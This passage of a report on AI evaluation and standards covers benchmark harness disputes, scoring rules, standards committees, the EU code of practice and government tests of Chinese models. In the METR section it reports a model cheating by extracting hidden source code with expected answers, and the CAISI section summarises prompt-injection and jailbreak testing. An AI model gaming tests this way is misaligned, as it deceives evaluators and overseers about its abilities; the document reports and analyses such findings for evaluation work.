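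OpenAI could then claim to have overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent. However, OpenAI's score came from the public games and Anthropic's from the official hidden ones, and OpenAI had changed the settings only for its own model. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, still accepted part of the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

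ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses when the model came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the hidden games was 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

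The case for the standard harness is that it gives every developer the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the notes it chooses to keep. The case for OpenAI's harness is that developers train models to work with particular memory features and customers use the models with those features, so a test without them doesn't measure the product customers use. The score from OpenAI's harness is probably more useful to a customer choosing a product, and the standard score to a researcher comparing models.

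TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are correct, but they aren't comparable because only the older model's came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still a huge improvement.

Comparing OpenAI's score of 99.9 per cent with Anthropic's 30.2 would be no fairer. Strands Agents, an agent-software vendor, claims that its own harness, the software around the model, raised Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. The company is promoting its own product, and its test may not have included the hidden games. But if the claim is even roughly right, much of the apparent gap between the two companies' models comes from their harnesses. ARC Prize now plans to report results from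 both kinds of harness under separate labels. This will make the comparison fair only if it also runs competitors' models with their own best memory features.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, and did so more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

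METR usually counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) was about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting those attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

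Such a rule can also decide which of two models wins. In a simplified example, two hypothetical models each attempt 100 tasks and receive a percentage score.

| | Honest passes | Cheats | Failures | Cheating is failure | Cheating left out | Cheating is success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Model B | 55 | 2 | 43 | 55% | 56% | 57% |

B wins under the first rule and A under the other two. Each rule has something to be said for it:

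- Treating cheating as failure makes sense to a customer who wants working software, since a stolen answer is useless for a new problem. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats might also have managed the task honestly.
- Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing what would have happened. But METR lost all its data on several long tasks that way, and if a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, the remaining ones make it look too capable.
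- Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get done by any means, which matters to somebody worried about hacking. The result then depends heavily on how many bugs the evaluator left in its tests.

It isn't obvious which figure each side would prefer. OpenAI might like 270 hours as an advertisement but dislike it as a warning, and a safety campaigner might want to quote it as a warning. METR was in a fairly strong position because it already had a standard rule and published the other two results next to the one from that rule. If it had chosen the rule after seeing the scores, either side could have accused it of picking the number it wanted.

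### Competitors and owners as judges

A company sometimes has to judge a benchmark that its own products compete on. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it had helped create, because models had probably seen some of the tasks in training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety had also adopted SWE-bench Pro and ran every model in the same setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

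Later that year OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Five software engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Many tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions didn't mention, while others let incomplete solutions pass.

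The best models' pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the engineers were right that only 65.9 per cent of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3 per cent must have passed many broken ones. It may have guessed the missing details, remembered the original code, or benefited from a weak test, none of which shows much programming skill.

OpenAI could have had a selfish reason to discredit SWE-bench Pro, such as a competitor's lead on it, but there are some signs that this wasn't its only reason. It had condemned its own benchmark first, it described its procedure, and Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found models copying solutions from the projects' histories. Competitors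 could check whether OpenAI benefited by rescoring every model without the tasks it rejected. The suspicion would be hard to maintain if OpenAI's position barely changed.

The owner of SWE-bench Pro also had ties to one of the competing developers. Scale AI released the benchmark in September 2025, three months after Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale mainly sold training data to AI developers. Soon after the deal, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had begun winding this down before the deal.

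Yet OpenAI recommended Scale's benchmark eight months after Meta bought its stake in Scale. Developers apparently worried less about using a published test from a competitor's affiliate than about giving it their data orders, which reveal what they are training their models to do. They could download the public tasks and run them without telling Scale anything. The hidden tasks in such a benchmark would be more sensitive, because Meta could gain from seeing them.

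Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may lead to the same kind of conflict. The Next Web reported that Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026 and promised to keep the platform open. Hugging Face hosts models, datasets and leaderboards. Nvidia releases its own models and sells chips to most of the developers concerned. As the owner, Nvidia could favour its own products in search results or learn early which models are gaining users.

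There seems to be no public evidence so far that Nvidia has done this or that rivals have left because of the purchase. ARC Prize, which isn't a rival, still says it publishes detailed results for its first two benchmarks on Hugging Face. It would be a stronger sign of continued acceptance if AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, relied on a Hugging Face leaderboard that ranked AMD's hardware. If Chinese developers began to release their models elsewhere first, that would suggest that acceptance was declining, though American export rules could also be the reason.

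### How chip makers check one another

Competing chip makers have found a way to judge their chips together. In December 2023, AMD and Nvidia argued in public about whose chip ran Meta's Llama 2 faster, and each objected to the software or settings behind the other's figures. The dispute resembled the one over ARC-AGI-3. In August 2024, AMD entered its chip in MLPerf, a set of speed tests run by the MLCommons consortium, and its Llama 2 result came close to that of the Nvidia chip in the dispute.

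An MLPerf round works roughly like this:

1. Working groups that include the competitors agree on the tasks, the accuracy that a system must reach, and the rules. They fix these before the deadline for results.
2. Each company runs the tests on its own machines and submits its results with its code, logs and a description of the system. In the "closed" division everyone must use an equivalent model, so that the comparison is about the hardware and its software. An "open" division allows other changes, and MLCommons lists its results separately.
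3. In the training tests, a company has to run each task several times. MLPerf discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the others, so nobody can publish only a lucky run.
4. The companies inspect one another's submissions and raise objections, which a review committee decides. In the training tests, a company may also adopt better tuning settings that it finds in a competitor's submission and run again. This makes it less of an advantage to have spent more money searching for good settings.
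5. MLCommons publishes the results together. It can later mark a result as invalid if somebody shows that it broke the rules.

The competitors have the skill and motive to find one another's tricks, and they have to show their own code to take part. Competitors who helped write the rules and had a chance to object find it harder to reject the result afterwards.

MLPerf has limits, though. Companies choose which tests to enter, so they can skip those they would lose, and they may withdraw an entry during review, before it is made public. Entering takes a lot of engineering, which favours large firms, and some chip makers have rarely or never taken part. Companies that sell or buy the equipment also write most of the rules, and they have little reason to ask for a test that would embarrass all of them.

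Speed is also easier to agree about than most of what AI evaluators measure, because everyone wants faster chips and timing them shows which is fastest. Laboratories would find it harder to inspect one another's runs on a test of hacking ability, because the logs could reveal dangerous methods, private reasoning or the hidden tasks. They could still use a few public examples to review the harness, the settings and the scoring code. In such a review, OpenAI would have raised its complaint about discarded reasoning before ARC Prize scored any models.

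### Settling the rules before the results

A benchmark maker could adopt most of this without founding a consortium. Before testing a new model, it would publish the harness, the budget, the number of attempts, how it handles cheating, and a list of everyone who has seen the tasks. It would try the rules on older models and invite developers to object, since a developer who doesn't yet know how its next model will score has less to gain from skewing the rules. If two rules were both reasonable, it would say in advance which one determines the headline result, and publish the result under the other rule beside it. When it found errors, it would rescore all the models under a new version number, as Epoch did with FrontierMath.

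Epoch AI already sets several of these conditions for a newer test of mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt at a problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The single attempt prevents anyone from publishing the best of 27 attempts, at least in Epoch's official runs, and the budget stops a rich developer from raising its score by spending more.

ARC Prize also has written rules. Staff with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about it, three academics review the testing policy, and ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of a new model's release, even if a sponsor dislikes them. Another rule could put off smaller developers. A company that sells its model through a commercial interface needs more than $10 million in monthly revenue to qualify for the verified leaderboard. ARC Prize argues that companies with many customers are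 under pressure to build models that do well outside the benchmark, but a small open-weight developer might see only a rule that keeps it out.

A rule fixed in advance also has to apply to the winner. ARC Prize's policy caps a single run on its hidden tasks at $10,000, yet every Astra run in its published table cost more than $17,000. There may be a good reason, such as a cap that nobody had updated for the new benchmark, but a competitor whose model had to stop at $10,000 would still have a fair complaint.

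## Deciding who sits and votes on a standards committee

ARC Prize can rewrite its rules when a developer makes a good complaint, but a formal standards body must get new text through a committee. Two committees do much of this work for AI. ISO and IEC share JTC 1/SC 42, which *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls the most active body in international AI standards. CEN and CENELEC are writing their AI Act standards in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Only countries vote on the drafts, through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, but many of the people who write the drafts and represent countries work for technology companies.

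### From proposal to ballot

Countries that take an active part in an ISO/IEC committee are its participating members. Under the current directives, ISO/IEC (2026), a standard goes through five main stages:

1. **Proposal.** A national body, or another group with the right to do so, proposes the standard, nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and in all but small committees at least five must promise to send experts.
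2. **Drafting.** The experts form a working group and continue until they reach consensus on a draft. They act in a personal capacity and don't represent their country.
3. **Comment.** National bodies send comments, normally within eight weeks, and the committee must respond to all of them. The chair then decides whether there is consensus.
4. **Enquiry ballot.** Every national body has 12 weeks to vote on the draft and comment on it.
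5. **Final ballot.** National bodies have six weeks to vote on the final text. A draft that passed the enquiry ballot and needs no technical changes skips this stage.

To pass either ballot, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those of other countries, may be against it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. The table applies these rules to a committee with 30 participating members.

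| Participating members (for–against) | Other countries (for–against) | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–7 | None vote | 76.7% | 23.3% | Passes |
| 22–8 | None vote | 73.3% | 26.7% | Fails |
| 22–7, one abstains | None vote | 75.9% | 24.1% | Passes |
| 22–8 | 10–0 | 73.3% | 20.0% | Passes |
| 23–7 | 6–4 | 76.7% | 27.5% | Fails |

If no other countries vote, eight of the 30 can block a draft that the other 22 support, but the draft passes if one of the eight abstains. Votes from countries outside the committee can also make a draft pass or fail.

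JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, has some of its own procedures, set out in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), but it has used the same two tests. ISO/IEC 29500, a draft standard for office documents, failed a vote there in September 2007. Quality Digest reports that after a meeting on the comments, countries had 30 days to change their votes. The draft then passed with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against, so countries outside the committee must have been much less opposed than those inside.

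JTC 21 follows a similar route. Each country sends one delegation, and the chair judges whether there is consensus on a draft. The rules in CEN-CENELEC (2026) then require a 12-week enquiry with a vote, usually followed by an eight-week final vote. People in a member country may comment during the enquiry even if they don't belong to its standards body, according to the European trade unions' *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025).

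European votes on standards give large countries more weight. If CEN leads a project, a draft needs 55 per cent of the votes, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all those voting. Suppose 20 countries with 500 million people vote, and only the three largest, with 185 million, vote against. The draft fails because the other 17 have only 63 per cent of the population, although they cast 85 per cent of the votes. If CENELEC leads, a draft needs a simple majority and 71 per cent of the weighted votes. When the Commission has requested the standard, as it did for the AI Act, both organisations also count the votes of a core group (essentially the EU countries and close partners such as Norway) separately. If the two counts differ, the core group's result decides.

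A standard that passes the vote still needs the European Commission's endorsement, given through a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Replying to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. They advise on the law but do not vote or draft standards.

### Getting into the room early

By the time countries vote, the experts have usually settled most of the text. ISO/IEC's directives define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. But the committee's leaders decide which interests are important, and may proceed despite an objection they have tried and failed to resolve. A company therefore gains a lot by having people in the working group from the start.

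Taking part in a standards committee costs money. Members pay a fee to their national body, and experts typically cover their own travel. Reading the existing standards is also expensive. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) puts the price of the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022 at about $2,500. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an anonymous expert recalls an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who "all have the same line manager".

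Companies also supply many of the editors. The directives require an editor to follow the group's instructions and set aside any national position, though this requirement doesn't mention an employer's position. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at the international standards JTC 21 was drawing on and found that six of the seven with a named editor had one from a company.

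The dispute over the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 shows why committee membership matters. A Microsoft employee edited it at SC 42 and then edited the matching item at JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. But ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert said that the ISO definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. After a delay of more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The companies that wrote the first version didn't get what they wanted, but JTC 21 still used their text as its starting point.

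Companies can also influence a committee through the national delegations. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of them, including Ireland's, and in February 2024 JTC 21 held a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that the host country's standards body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next meeting. A delegation's leader must present the position that the national committee agreed on. But an expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object, and no voting rule can prevent that.

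### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish lists of participants, and their code of conduct forbids people at meetings from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 or whom others described as involved, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies (together 55 per cent). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent).

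The 55 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Without the consultants, companies' share falls to 38 per cent, and outsiders don't know whom the consultants were working for. The Commission said at the time that the committee had more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says more than 300. The 78 people from companies and consultancies would make up at least 39 per cent of a committee of 200, or at least 26 per cent of one of 300. Consultants seem likely to advertise their membership more than others do, since they win clients by advertising their expertise, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that groups differ in this way.

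The Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It said there were clearly more civil society experts than in work on other safety laws. But it had no official figures, and in August 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

The Commission's defence holds for some questions. People who build neural networks probably know best how to measure whether one is robust, and a committee without them could write a test that nobody can run. Their expertise helps much less in deciding how much discrimination by a hiring system is acceptable, which the AI Act largely leaves open. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, warns that a company could complete every required step for detecting bias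 and still sell a system that harms people.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants the experts' affiliations to be public and consultants to name their clients. It complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied that standards work is a private, market-driven activity and that it may not interfere with technical content. That doesn't seem a strong reason to keep affiliations secret. The French, British and Dutch national committees publish their members, which is how Corporate Europe Observatory could count them.

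### Who is missing

More than half of the company representatives at JTC 21 came from European firms, usually one from each. Nearly a quarter came from American firms, which were more likely to send several. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees there. All four people counted from Chinese companies worked for Huawei, so none were from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The count doesn't mention OpenAI or Anthropic.

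Chinese influence was greater at the international level, where a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. People from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. There are no recent figures for ISO and IEC as a whole, but a 2004 study found that companies and consultants made up about half of ISO's participants and campaign groups about 3 per cent.

Small firms and civil society face similar obstacles in Europe. Only two of the 89 members of the British committee on AI came from civil society. Under EU law, four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment are entitled to take part and receive funding to do so, but they have no vote. Most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted said that the barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes and the complexity of the process, were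 prohibitive. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the same concern about small and medium-sized firms.

Corporate Europe Observatory's count has no category for open-source developers. Some work for companies that already have seats, but a volunteer who maintains a popular model has no employer to pay the fees. The committee also has trouble finding people. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who leads one of its working groups, appeals for more experts on datasets and bias and offers to take suggestions by email. Outsiders can contribute an idea this way, but they won't be in the room to defend it if someone from a large company wants to remove it.

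In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, academics propose a second track for digital laws, with the European Commission presiding over the drafting. The EU has already tried something similar for the largest AI models.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The EU commissioned a voluntary code of practice to show companies how to meet those duties, rather than wait for formal standards. The EU itself chose the chairs of the working groups, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and other academics. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part.

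Model developers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants couldn't attend. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this in January 2025 and expected the developers to do most of the work on the code, but the Commission credits independent experts with preparing it. In either case, the companies that had to follow the code had the best chance to explain what they could accept.

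The code came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) quotes its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission had already made clear that companies could leave out chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

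Elon Musk's xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter but criticized the rest of the code as "overreach", TechInformed reported. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers were still not on the list. At least one small company, Accexible, was listed in April but not in September, for reasons that aren't clear. The main American signatories have stayed. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety practices matched the code. This was OpenAI's own account, published just before the Commission could start issuing fines.

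### Seats and legal force

Signing the code is optional, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. It says that developers that sign can expect "increased trust". An open licence doesn't exempt the developer of a model that poses systemic risk.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, about safety, security and independent evaluation, went to companies including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives misleading answers can be fined, and the Commission may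 go on to test the model itself.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and had also sent requests to Chinese firms. The requests didn't mean any company had broken the law. Arab 48 says the replies were about safety and security, but Mondaq gives the figure of 30 for requests about training data, so it is uncertain what the Commission asked the Chinese firms.

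Legal force explains these events better than the distribution of seats does. Dozens of companies replied to the Commission, and its requests reached Chinese developers that had never signed the code. Meta refused to sign even though, as a model developer, it had privileged access to the chairs. The stated objections of Meta and xAI were about the code's requirements, not about who had written it.

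The law has produced compliance more than acceptance. Meta faces the same duties as Google but prefers to meet them in its own way. A company may answer a binding letter from the Commission and still think the Commission is biased. Signing is better evidence of acceptance, but it is still weak, because signatories also get less paperwork and more legal certainty. A law is not always necessary. Competing chip makers follow MLPerf's shared rules without one because they want a comparison that their customers will believe, whereas few AI developers gain anything from a strict rule on copyright.

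Nobody has tested whether balanced seats would do better, because neither JTC 21 nor the code's workshops had them. They would probably matter most to trade unions and civil liberties groups, which face no fines and complain mainly about how the standards are made. Broader membership can also change the text. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 began only when the standard reached JTC 21, whose members are more varied than SC 42's. According to the expert who sat on both committees, nobody at SC 42 had challenged the standard's definition of risk. Companies will mostly follow whatever JTC 21 produces, because that will be the easiest way to comply with the AI Act. The code will face a harder test when the Commission first rules against a signatory, which could then change its model or withdraw its signature and argue that it complies by other means.

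## Testing by governments with a side in the competition

In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing agency, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI chose the tests and the competitors, and its parent, the Commerce Department, announced the result. DeepSeek had no vote on the evaluation, whereas a country that dislikes a draft standard can vote against it.

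### The DeepSeek report

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini also cost 35 per cent less on average for similar results.

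The gaps in security were much larger. When CAISI planted malicious instructions where an AI agent would find them, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow them. With a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals), it answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

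CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates are fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives them as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that it showed American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes disclaimers in which CAISI calls its measurements methodologically limited and denies that the report asserts any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general". Lutnick's statement is hard to reconcile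 with these disclaimers.

### What open-weight developers objected to

Eric Hartford makes open-weight models that he describes as uncensored, so he has a stake in how governments treat models with weak safeguards. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the report a "political hit piece disguised as science". His objections to the measurements and his objections to how officials presented them deserve separate answers.

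On the measurements, he complains that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks. This is true, though keeping tasks private, as FrontierMath does, also keeps the answers out of training data. He says that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss. However, NIST's summary compares DeepSeek's security results with those of American models as a group, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is specific to DeepSeek and how much arises because open models generally have fewer safeguards. He also describes the cost finding as a claim about the price per token, but CAISI compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them.

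His best point is that CAISI tested for only one government's propaganda. Questions about Communist Party narratives can show that DeepSeek repeats them, but not whether American models repeat claims the US government favours just as readily. Adding questions about claims that American officials would like people to believe would not invalidate the DeepSeek result, and would make it much easier to interpret.

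Better tests would not resolve Hartford's complaints about framing. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, but running the downloaded model on one's own computer does not. Hartford accuses NIST of blurring the two by counting downloads in a national security warning. He accepts that developers should worry about jailbreaks and censorship, but as engineering problems that apply to any model. He and CAISI therefore disagree less about the security numbers than about how American businesses should respond to them.

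The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the framing along with the findings, and attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report. In NIST's announcement, the phrase comes from Lutnick, and the list of CAISI's tasks uses similar words. A Chinese engineer who read only the news would reasonably have thought that the testers themselves had called her company an adversary.

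### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and a joint study of hacking ability with the British institute UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Published | Model | Less favourable findings | More favourable findings |
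|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 as an agent in hacking and software work; heavily censored in Chinese | Most capable Chinese model at its release; relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Never refused to develop software exploits; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; no publicly known hijacking attack worked on it |
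| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well behind the best American models at hacking; its safeguards didn't prevent attacks | Ahead of GLM-5.2 at hacking |

DeepSeek rated V4 higher than CAISI did. Its technical report put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI based its estimate on item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

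1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then fits the scores to all the results at once and converts them to a scale on which every 400 extra points means ten times the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

The result depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 averaged 90.6 per cent and Opus 4.6 averaged 88.8, which is consistent with DeepSeek's claim. On the other four, which covered hacking, programming and abstract puzzles, V4 averaged 49 per cent, Opus 4.6 averaged 62 and GPT-5.5 averaged 77. DeepSeek and CAISI could therefore both have reported their results honestly.

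CAISI also gives each of five subjects equal weight, so one hacking benchmark counts as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 14 points in a simple average of all nine benchmarks and by 20 when the subjects are weighted equally. GPT-5.5 wins either way, but a developer who is strong in mathematics would prefer the simple average. CAISI had also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, which is weak evidence for a fifth of the total.

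CAISI appears to have tried to be fair. It finalized its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. When it tested GLM-5.2, it used the developer's prompt for mathematics; scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

The security comparison is less straightforward because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with the filters their developers add for the public. CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.ai's own service. The comparison is therefore suited to people who plan to download the model, but may mislead people who would use it through Z.ai. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards however well its developer trained it, so open-weight developers will keep losing this part of the comparison.

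Favourable findings about a rival country's models should raise trust in CAISI, but some should raise it more than others. An American official who wants a bigger budget or tighter export controls can use a finding that a Chinese model is strong as easily as a finding that it is weak. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's V4 was often the cheaper choice is harder to explain as politics, particularly because Lutnick's department had earlier listed cost among DeepSeek's failings.

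News coverage could still make the findings sound worse for China than they were. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said the V4 evaluation showed that Chinese models were losing ground, but CAISI described a lead of roughly eight months as typical.

### The British study of open models

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison, limited to hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute acknowledged that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had made no special effort to get the most out of them.

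The American results are similar. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But the two institutes share research and tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they worked separately.

CAISI's charts show the gap between the United States and China, while the British study shows the gap between closed and open models, although the leading open models it names are both Chinese. CAISI's version suggests a race between countries. From the British version, a government can estimate roughly how long it has before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. DeepSeek may find the British version less hostile, but a campaigner for open models could find it worse because it makes openness the subject.

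Scores on such tests can vary from one report to the next. In the joint study of Kimi K3, K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The best American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points between reports may not mean much.

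The institutes also tested whether K3 could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Each attempt was also limited to 100 million tokens, which could put a model that reasons at length at a disadvantage. The average number of steps and the ExploitBench scores are therefore better evidence of the gap than the single success. The institutes called the study preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 had limited what they could run.

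### Domestic politics

The American agency has also had political trouble at home. In March 2024, when the agency was still called the AI Safety Institute, the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who founded the centre from which METR later separated. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

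The story relied on anonymous sources. A month later, the Commerce Department confirmed the appointment by naming Christiano head of AI safety, but nobody has publicly established how many employees objected, and none seems to have publicly resigned over it. They reportedly worried about his beliefs. The institute had barely begun work, so no slanted finding had prompted their concern.

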